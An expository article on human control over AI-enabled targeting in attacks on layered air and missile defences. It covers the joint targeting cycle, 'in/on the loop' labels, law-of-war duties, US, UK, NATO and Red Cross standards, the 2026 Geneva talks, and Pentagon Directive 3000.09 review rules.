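# Human control over AI-enabled targeting in joint fires and attacks on layered defences

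## Layered defences, joint fires and the role of AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend strikes and guide weapons. Human control over AI-enabled targeting is the question of how far people, rather than software, decide what a force attacks. This question is especially hard to settle in attacks on layered defences, the overlapping networks of sensors, missiles, jammers and command posts that a state uses to try to keep an enemy out of a region or limit what the enemy can do there. These networks contain many targets, some of which can drive away within minutes, and their jammers can disrupt the radio links a commander would use to supervise a weapon.

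### What A2/AD means

American officers call these defences anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD. The Pentagon's 2012 *Joint Operational Access Concept*, which the National Security Archive has published, defines anti-access as the actions and weapons, usually long-range, that stop a force from entering an area of operations. Area denial has a shorter reach and, as Chatham House's *Myths and misconceptions around Russian military intent* defines it, limits what a force can do inside the area.

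The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for long-range comparisons of military power, was running wargames on such capabilities in the early and mid-1990s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The term caught on in the early 2000s, while the office was concentrating on China (LaGrone, 2016, *CNO Richardson*). Much of the early worry was about bases. In *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, Krepinevich, Watts and Work (2003) argued that future opponents had watched American-led forces rout Iraq twice after an undisturbed build-up nearby, and would look for ways to prevent another such build-up.

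In a layered defence, early-warning radars and satellites detect an approaching force and report over data links to command posts, which assign targets to missile batteries. Ballistic and cruise missiles threaten distant ports and airfields. Krepinevich and colleagues listed anti-ship missiles and submarines for the waters nearer home, with mines, coastal submarines and small attack craft close to the shore. They also listed fighters and surface-to-air missiles to defend the airspace above. Jammers use noise to disrupt the attacker's radar, radio and satellite navigation.

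States emphasise different parts of a layered defence. According to *Let's Talk AirSea Battle*, a 2010 post on a defence blog, China had by then developed and tested anti-satellite and cyber weapons that could cripple American targeting networks. Russia has unusually deep air defences. An attacker who destroyed the systems of its aerospace forces would still face "an incredible amount" belonging to its ground forces, according to an analyst in Armada International's *Offensive Content*. For Iran, geography matters as much as hardware. Krepinevich and colleagues listed the Persian Gulf among the regions where choke points and narrow waters could make naval operations difficult. Richardson, in *Deconstructing A2AD*, recalled briefing maps with red arcs extending from the coasts of countries like China or Iran.

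Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, wrote that article in 2016 to explain why the Navy would stop using the acronym on its own. He argued that the phenomenon is not new, because rivals have always tried to see and hit farther than each other. He also argued that "denial" describes what the defender hopes for but people read it as a fact, and that the term encourages planners to think only about fighting from outside the arcs and distracts them from unsolved problems. Benitez (2017), an Air Force officer, objected that the term has no fixed meaning. The Soviet SA-2 missile, which shot down Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane in 1960 and 190 aircraft in the Vietnam War, would have counted as A2/AD in its day but would not now. CNAS (2020), a Washington think-tank, wrote that A2/AD had become an intellectual "junk drawer" for almost every Chinese and Russian challenge.

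The Russian case has drawn the sharpest criticism. Kofman (2019) argued in *It's Time to Talk About A2/AD* that American strategists had largely misdiagnosed it. Stratagem's *Russian A2/AD* describes one form of the mistake, which is to simulate NATO against a single missile system, the S-400, or against the small garrison in Kaliningrad, and leave out the rest of Russia's forces. The term A2/AD remained in use despite these criticisms. Tangredi, who sided with Richardson, admitted in *CNO vs A2AD* that the admiral had made no headway with the rest of the Pentagon.

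For targeting, the critics have the stronger argument. Richardson's most useful point was that a defender's successful shot depends on a complex chain of events, and an attacker can interrupt any link. A force strikes particular radars, launchers and command posts rather than an A2/AD zone as a whole, and somebody has to choose those targets.

### Joint fires and the targeting cycle

Joint fires are attacks in which two or more services coordinate their weapons towards a common aim. Layered defences make them necessary. Krepinevich and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that Marines could not fly a battalion inland past modern surface-to-air missiles until the Air Force had suppressed the missiles, which means disabling them and their radars temporarily or permanently. The Navy could not do this with its Tomahawk cruise missiles, because analysts believed one Russian system could shoot those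 down too.

Somebody must therefore decide which target comes first, who strikes it and whose aircraft are in the way. American forces do this through a six-phase cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the cycle, and officers still study it under the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). The table follows an invented target, a truck that carries and fires long-range surface-to-air missiles, through the six phases.

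| Phase | What people do | The missile launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits, and may delegate approval of targets | The commander ranks such launchers high because they keep friendly aircraft away |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Analysts study enemy systems, check the intelligence and build target lists | Analysts work out which radar and command post the launcher depends on |
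| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians | Planners compare a bomb, a ground-launched missile and jamming |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves the plan and gives each service its tasks | The air component gets the launcher |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan the attack in detail and carry it out | An aircrew looks for the launcher and strikes it |
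| 6. Combat assessment | Staff judge the result and may recommend another strike | Analysts look for signs that it can no longer fire |

In practice the phases overlap and staff revisit them. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes essentially the same six steps in NATO, drawing on talks with more than fifty military practitioners and on an earlier edition of the alliance's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). In NATO, target selection begins before phase 1, when member governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences, and pass them to the commander.

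Doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity that appear during operations. Some planned targets are "scheduled" for a strike at a fixed time, as the launcher's home garrison might be. Others are "on-call", meaning that planners have agreed what to do but are waiting to learn where the target is. Targets of opportunity are those that staff knew about but had not selected, or did not expect at all, such as a launcher that drives out of an unwatched forest. The two categories overlap, because forces normally strike an on-call target by the dynamic method once they find it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in both, but accept that staff may know a fleeting target in less detail when they attack it.

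The dynamic method has six steps, all within phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. In the find step, a satellite might pick up a vehicle that may be the launcher. To fix it, staff point more sensors at the vehicle, confirm what it is, refine its position to the accuracy the weapon needs and estimate how long it will stay. Then they track it, and if they lose it they will probably have to fix it again. Most of the decisions fall in the target step, where staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, the order has to reach the shooter, and the shooter has to understand it. The first assessment covers whether the weapon hit and what it seems to have damaged.

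The doctrine allows a short cut that does not depend on AI. When an aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew may complete the first five steps from that aircraft, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

Army formations use a different scheme: decide, detect, deliver, assess. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) places many decisions in the first step. Before anyone has seen a launcher, the commander approves a list of the targets whose loss would most help the plan, the standards for accepting a report as a target, and guidance on how to attack each kind. The standards can be numerical; in one example, cannon need an enemy artillery battery's position to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it only to within a kilometre. Staff also compare the age of a report with the target's "dwell time", which is how long such a unit normally stays in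 place. If the sighting of the launcher is older than that, they must verify it before they call it a target. A good part of the human judgement therefore goes into rules about classes of target, which other people or software later apply to particular targets.

### Where AI enters

Decision-support software, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, detects, ranks or recommends while a person decides. For the launcher, it might find the truck in thousands of satellite images, predict where it will go next and propose the nearest suitable aircraft for an officer to approve or refuse. AI can also be used in the weapon itself. Under US policy, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A missile that flies to a valley, searches for launchers and dives on the one it recognises would qualify,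 but one that an officer fires at a chosen truck would not. Weapons that search for radar signals raise similar questions.

Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, matched AI methods to each of the Army's four targeting steps: decision trees and game theory to anticipate the enemy, pattern recognition to detect targets, optimisation to pair them with weapons, and clustering to help estimate damage. The study he built on rejected naïve Bayes classifiers because they treat speed, altitude and heading as unrelated. It also rejected random forests because they could not give reasons for their results, which is a legal problem for a commander who must justify the strike.

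In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, the retired general who planned the 1991 air attack on Iraq, distinguished between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction fairly describes who gives the order, but it leaves out most of the work that comes before. Intelligence personnel arguably perform some 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, Ekelhof writes, and staff select targets over several phases before anyone touches a weapon. If software mistakes a fuel truck for the launcher at the find step, and nobody catches the error, the officer at the approval step sees a target that is well documented as a launcher. Ekelhof thinks software need not erode control, since a better picture of the battlefield could give commanders more of it. She objects that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons when it should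 look at autonomous targeting.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of the human role mostly use three labels. When a person is "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. When a person is "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself while that person watches and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

Even specialists use the terms loosely. Crifasi wants commanders to remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop decision-making, although a commander who must approve each strike is in the loop as the term is usually understood.

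A bigger difficulty is that one strike contains several decisions. Suppose an officer approves the launch of the searching missile, and twenty minutes later, with no radio link, the missile selects one of two trucks. The officer was in the loop for the launch but out of it for the choice of truck. Ekelhof describes an everyday case from aircraft self-defence, in which the crew flick a "consent" switch at the start of a mission and the electronics later release decoy flares without further approval. One can argue for any of the three labels in that case. Humans can also be out of the loop without any AI. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a land mine, once laid, cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to recall.

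The labels also leave out how much time and information the officer has. An officer counts as in the loop whether they have an hour and full video of the launcher or ten seconds and a coloured dot on a map. It is more informative to ask which decision a person took, on what evidence, and until when anyone could reverse it.

### Three pressures towards autonomy

One pressure on targeting is that targets move. The U.S. Army notes that developing a target may take weeks or months at a joint headquarters, and potentially minutes to hours in a tactical unit. A launcher can fire and drive away before a request has gone up the chain of command and come back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's remedy in 2018 was mostly organisational, with rehearsals and as many decisions as possible taken in advance. Software can shorten the search and the pairing of weapon with target, but it is less clear whether it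 can shorten the checks. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, examines the frictions that come from squeezing decisions into less time. According to the UK Defence Journal, they criticise a principle adopted by the team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to join up the forces' digital systems, and argue that legal and ethical safeguards can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object.

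Losing communications links also puts pressure on human control. The U.S. Army tells its leaders to prepare to fight without some or all of the support they expect from other services, and assigns staff to work out how "denied, degraded, and disrupted" space services would affect targeting. If jamming cuts the link to a missile in flight, the missile can abort, fly on to the last position that a person approved, or search for the target itself, depending on its design. Only searching is likely to work against a launcher that has since moved. This is the best military argument for autonomy in the weapon, but it directly weakens supervision, because the jamming that blocks a new approval also blocks an order to stop.

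Targeting staffs also struggle with the volume of data. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, a paper from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, says NATO cannot process large volumes of data quickly or attack hundreds of targets a day. It proposes using AI and cloud computing, among other measures, to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. These problems are a reason to use AI for decision support, which does not require autonomous weapons. But if people still check every target, the same staff producing ten times as many will have a tenth of the time for each. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that American forces used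 AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours in the 2026 fighting against Iran. That averages roughly one target every three minutes, though planners may have prepared many of them long before.

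## What law and policy require of the humans in charge

An officer has the same legal duties whether there are three minutes or three days to consider a target. These duties come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Their fullest statement is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The protocol does not mention software or specify how large a part a person must play in an attack. Governments have set their own policy standards to fill that gap, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade seeking a common one.

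### Duties in an attack

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Whether a strike was lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, not on how many civilians it actually killed.

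The duty to take precautions sets out what the staff must do to apply these principles. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. The attacker must cancel or suspend the strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

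"Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account, so a pilot under fire is expected to check less than a headquarters planning next week's raids. AI speeds up the battle, which leaves less time for checks. But software that searches a week of drone video in seconds also makes some checks newly practicable, and a staff that has such software and skips the search has a weaker excuse.

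An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, but airports and weather services run radars too, so staff planning to attack a radar beside a road must first establish which kind it is. If it belongs to the air defences, the drivers on the road are still civilians, and someone must estimate how many of them will be within reach of the blast. Attacking at three in the morning, when the road should be empty, is a precaution if the operation can wait until then. If buses pull up next to the radar while the weapon is on its way, the estimate based on an empty road no longer holds, and whoever can still divert the weapon must reassess proportionality.

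A launcher parked in a town is also a military objective. Its commander may have broken the defender's duty to keep such equipment away from populated areas as far as feasible, but that does not release the attacker from its own duties. The attacker must still count the residents in full when estimating civilian harm, and must include harm from the foreseeable explosion of the launcher's own missiles. Waiting for the launcher to leave town may be a feasible precaution if it is idle, but probably not if it is about to fire on an aircraft. The law does not require a warning that would mostly prompt the crew to drive away. If the launcher does leave and a delivery lorry parks in its place, a weapon flying to the old coordinates is now headed for a civilian object.

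Software can count the buses, but nobody has a formula for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive". Governments provisionally agreed in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, that the law places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". So a person has to make the assessment, but the law is much less clear about when. An officer could assess a whole search area before launching a missile into it, and that would satisfy the rules as long as the assessment stays true until the missile strikes. It might stay true for an empty valley, but it is hard to see how it could for a town at midday.

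### Four wordings and one launcher

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares this standard with those of Britain and NATO. Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for AI, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy behind it refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

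The requirement in each of these depends mostly on what counts as "appropriate", and none sets a fixed minimum. They differ more in their nouns. A commander can finish exercising judgement before launch, whereas oversight suggests that somebody keeps watching. NATO's wording covers AI in defence generally, from logistics to weapons, and is mainly about making a person accountable for the result.

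The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase in the headline of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to governments that November. "Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but the ICRC attaches conditions that an outsider could check. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military radars, because other objects change status. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective by use, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon finds it. In a position published in 2021, the ICRC also recommended limiting how long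 and how widely such a weapon may search, using it only where civilians are absent, and ensuring that a human can intervene in time.

The table applies the four standards to three cases involving the launcher. In the first, software recommends a strike on a particular launcher in the town and an officer approves it. In the other two, an officer sends a missile to search for launchers of that type, and jamming then cuts the missile's radio link. The entries are interpretations, since no government has published answers to these cases.

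| Standard | Officer approves a strike on one launcher in the town | Missile searches an empty valley | Missile searches the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: appropriate human judgement | Permitted | Permitted after special review, if the commander could judge the area and the limits before launch | No bar in the wording; the law of war is the obstacle |
| UK: appropriate human oversight | Permitted | Probably permitted, since the context is simple | Doubtful, since the context calls for more than a decision at launch |
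| NATO: judgement, care and clear responsibility | Permitted, if someone is clearly responsible | The same | No bar in the wording; the law of war is the obstacle |
| Red Cross: meaningful human control | Outside the proposed rules on autonomous weapons | Permitted at most with tight limits; the lost link counts against it | Prohibited |

The four standards give different results only when a weapon picks its own target near civilians. In the first column, which describes how armed forces use most of their targeting AI, all four allow the officer to approve the software's recommendation, so they barely help distinguish a good strike from a bad one. That judgment depends on two tests from the law of war, which are whether the officer verified the target and whether the expected harm was excessive.

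The Red Cross conditions would also allow autonomous attacks on some parts of a layered defence but not others. A missile that recognises a launcher truck would comply with the proposed ban on targeting people because the truck triggers the attack, even though its crew may die. Attacks on radars would also be allowed. An autonomous weapon could not attack a command post in a requisitioned office block, because the building is a military objective only by use. That limit seems reasonable, since a sensor cannot determine from the building's appearance whether the soldiers have moved out.

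American officials have objected to the word "control" because it suggests that someone directs the weapon throughout its flight, which a commander does not do even with an ordinary cruise missile. This is a reasonable objection to the slogan, but it has little force against the Red Cross's list, because a commander can satisfy most of the list before launch by choosing a small area and a short time.

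### Control over the process or over the last step

Ekelhof would say that a table like this one tests the wrong thing. She argues that people who agree on the need for human control have never settled whether it should apply to the weapon, its "critical functions" or each individual attack. Diplomats usually use "critical functions" to mean selecting and engaging a target, and they look for both in the weapon, although staff do most of the selecting earlier in the targeting cycle. If the process works, everyone involved can trace the launcher back to an aim the commander set. In her account, people negotiate and exercise control along this whole chain.

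She acknowledges that the chain does not always work, quoting a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". The case is useful because it shows that humans can approve every strike and still lose control of the campaign.

The idea of "meaningful human command" extends this argument. Commanders have never controlled each shot. They give subordinates an aim, limits and resources without seeing every decision that follows, and they are accountable for giving sensible orders to units they had reason to trust. On this view, a commander could treat a missile that searches for its own target similarly, by stating in advance what it may attack, where, until when and under which conditions it must abort. A careful order written the day before might involve more human judgement than a decision to fire made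 in ten seconds. This form of control suits operations against layered defences particularly well because it does not need a radio link. Its supporters still have to explain why a missile resembles a subordinate, since a lieutenant who finds a school next to the launcher can understand why the order no longer makes sense and refuse it.

That is also the main reply to Ekelhof. Early decisions are mostly about classes and plans, such as which types of launcher matter or which battery defends an airfield. The facts that make a particular strike unlawful often appear late, like the buses beside the radar or the lorry in the launcher's parking space. The duty to cancel exists because of such facts, and somebody or something has to be able to notice them. A second worry is that when forty people share control, each may assume that another has checked.

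Ekelhof's description of how targeting works is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the last decision is unnecessary. Control earlier in the process can replace it when little can change before impact, as with a warship far from shipping lanes or a radar in a desert. The more that can change, the more the late check matters, unless the people in charge limit the area and duration of the attack enough that little can change.

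### The talks in Geneva

Governments debate these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. Its decisions need consensus, so any country can block one, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. The formal expert group followed.

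In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to such weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another principle is that human-machine interaction can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. Supporters of "judgment" and supporters of "control" could both accept this wording, so it did little to settle their disagreement.

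From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Cove describes the same statement as a call for meaningful human control, but the quoted passages are about opening negotiations. The draft used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the end of the March 2026 session, more than seventy states were ready to negotiate on the draft, according to the peace organisation WILPF.

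The December 2025 version explained fairly concretely what that phrase involved. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human. States should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" matters for the jammed missile, because a missile that nobody can recall would still meet the condition if it destroyed itself when its search time ran out.

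The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. Shortly before the adoption, the chair read an interpretation into the record, which the United Nations has transcribed. Under this interpretation, targets that the people planning an attack have picked out themselves, such as one formation, are a "specific group of targets". If the planners instead give the system a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, it counts as autonomous. Four launchers that an analyst has found at a crossroads would therefore be a specific group, while "any launcher of this type in the valley" would be a class. This distinction is probably the most practical result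 of the talks, and it is close to the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Other parts of the text were weakened. The Red Cross reported that the July draft no longer limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. In the last week, delegates debated changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In a statement to the session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked them to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece told the United Nations meeting that it preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, after the text had been adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the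 last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia restated its position at the same meeting. It considers the existing law of war fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also thinks autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. In effect, each state would judge its own compliance, and Russia could send the searching missile into the town as long as its own lawyers found the strike lawful. Türkiye, which like the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, recorded a related interpretation before the adoption. It holds that the references to control and human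 judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

China said little at that meeting beyond supporting further rules and a mandate by consensus, but it was more specific in its 2022 working paper for the expert group. It proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Most readers think a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited, which makes the prohibited class very small. A government could therefore sign such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want against air defences. The jammed missile, for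 example, would fall outside the ban because it does not learn and an officer chose where to send it, though it would not be "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it.

At the review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other states proposed immediate negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia raised procedural objections, which was enough to block the proposal because the conference decides by consensus. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss presidency called this a significant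 step forward, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

The talks have therefore changed no legal duty for a commander planning a strike in December 2026. The agreed elements still show what governments with very different interests could all accept. Russia and China accepted a text that includes human judgement and control, but their agreement means less because Russia has explained that it takes those words to require little.

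### Allies with different standards

An article in The Cove describes a strike by an Australian commander in a coalition. A partner's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94, after the partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds and asks a lawyer over the radio whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. Published Australian doctrine does not settle the question. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

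A state cannot rely solely on an ally's verification of a target. An Australian commander may rely on allied intelligence when there is good reason to trust it, as coalitions always have, but must still decide on the attack and carry out whatever checks are feasible. If the ally's tool displays only a score and there is time to ask what it is based on, asking is a feasible check. Rules of engagement can also differ, so an Australian aircraft may be barred from attacking a target that an American aircraft over the same town is allowed to attack.

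A state that insists on meaningful human control can also help an ally carry out an attack that its own policy would forbid, even if all its own weapons meet that standard. Suppose it finds a launcher with its satellites and passes the position to an ally, whose missile then searches for the target on its own. The state can attach conditions to the data, such as an expiry time or a requirement to confirm the target again, but the ally has to be willing and able to honour them. Whether the state shares legal responsibility for the attack is a separate question.

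Shared weapons raise a similar problem. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of any new weapon they acquire, so a missile that has passed the Pentagon's process still needs a review in Australia or Britain. In a network, it is hard to define what must be reviewed. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that paragraph 25 covers whatever combination of components can operate together to select and engage a target. Different nodes may find the launcher on different days, so the combination that makes up the weapon can change and cannot always be determined in advance. Read literally, the paragraph could make an ally's sensor or analysis software part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply information to one. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded loose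 connections. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. That doubt affects whose lawyers must review what in a coalition network, where the sensor, the software and the missile may belong to three countries.

As a partial remedy, The Cove article proposes that units flag recommendations that rest on a partner's data or a recently updated model, and that the legal officer ask the commander five questions. These include whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the standard the tool reflects. The questions are the right ones, but in the article's scenario the lawyer has only thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Allies would have to settle most of the answers before the target appears on the screen, by agreeing what evidence must accompany a shared target and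 who must have checked it.

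## Approving a weapon or targeting system before use

Most of what an officer can find out in ninety seconds depends on choices that engineers, testers and lawyers made years earlier. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs many of those choices. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It sets out how officials approve autonomous weapons. News reports often describe it as a ban, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that it is not one.

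### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it, though the directive then calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A whole class of targets, such as all launchers of one model, does not count as a group, as in the interpretation read out in Geneva.

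Semi-autonomous weapons may track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot and home in by themselves. The category includes missiles that lock on only after launch, provided that crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. If an officer fires such a missile at a launcher in a valley, its classification as semi-autonomous depends partly on the crew's grounds for thinking that no second launcher is parked nearby.

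The same hardware can fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a group. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Under the directive, a weapon needs the stricter review if its makers intend even one of its modes to be autonomous. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that would have required that review unless it has passed. An inspector could not tell from the drone itself whether a unit was obeying this rule, because that depends on the settings and the orders.

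### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, which begins once a preliminary design has passed review. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding covers any operational use, including sending a prototype into combat.

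At the earlier stage, the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They verify that the design leaves commanders room for judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. Before fielding, they require demonstrations that trained operators can understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

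The table applies the directive's rules to some systems that might appear in a fight over layered defences.

| System | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one launcher an officer has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Missile that searches a valley for any launcher of one type | Yes | It selects the target itself |
| A ship's automatic defences against a missile salvo, with an operator watching | No | Exempt as supervised local defence against objects |
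| The same defences protecting an uncrewed vessel | No | Exempt under a separate clause |
| Device that stalls vehicle engines with radio waves | No | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Sea mine | No | Outside the directive altogether |
| Software that ranks launchers for an officer to approve | No | Outside the directive, unless it forms part of a weapon system |

Officials must review an approved weapon again if engineers substantially alter its algorithms, if commanders want to use it in different surroundings or against different targets, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. A missile approved to search for and attack launchers in open desert would probably need another review before it could do so along a crowded coast.

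In practice, the organisation that wants the weapon seems to decide whether a change is "substantial" or an exemption fits, before the three officials see anything. The directive calls for each exemption to be documented in writing, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons gives advice on whether a system needs review only if a service or agency asks for it. A service in a hurry has an incentive to describe its drone as semi-autonomous and not ask.

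Outsiders cannot check how often weapons go through the senior review. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Later that year the department still would not discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop (2023), a trade publication. Congress has since passed laws requiring that it receive notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, notice of any waiver, and a yearly report until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

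### Tests, limits on time and area, and waivers

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still be tested. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both undergo verification, which checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does the job its users need. Both also undergo realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must look for cyber weaknesses and unanticipated behaviour. After initial operational testing, any software changes require more tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

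For attacks on air defences, the clause about adversaries is the hardest to meet. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so testing a searching missile only against undisguised trucks in clear weather is not enough. Testers also have to guess what the enemy will do, and the enemy is likely to do something different after the first few strikes. To address this, the directive provides for monitoring after fielding to detect when changed conditions call for new tests.

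It sets no pass mark, however, such as a maximum share of attacks on the wrong object. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and officials must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly does not aim to reduce that risk to zero by never firing. A single fixed number would be hard to justify for both a torpedo in the open ocean and a drone over a town, but without one, reviewers decide what is acceptable, and the public does not see the standard they apply.

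The directive similarly requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", but sets no maximum for either. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. When jamming has cut the link, it can only end the engagement. If a commander intends a missile to search 400 square kilometres for two hours, the missile complies as long as it stays within those limits. The clause protects commanders from a weapon that exceeds their instructions, but the safety of civilians under the flight path also depends on whether those instructions are sensible.

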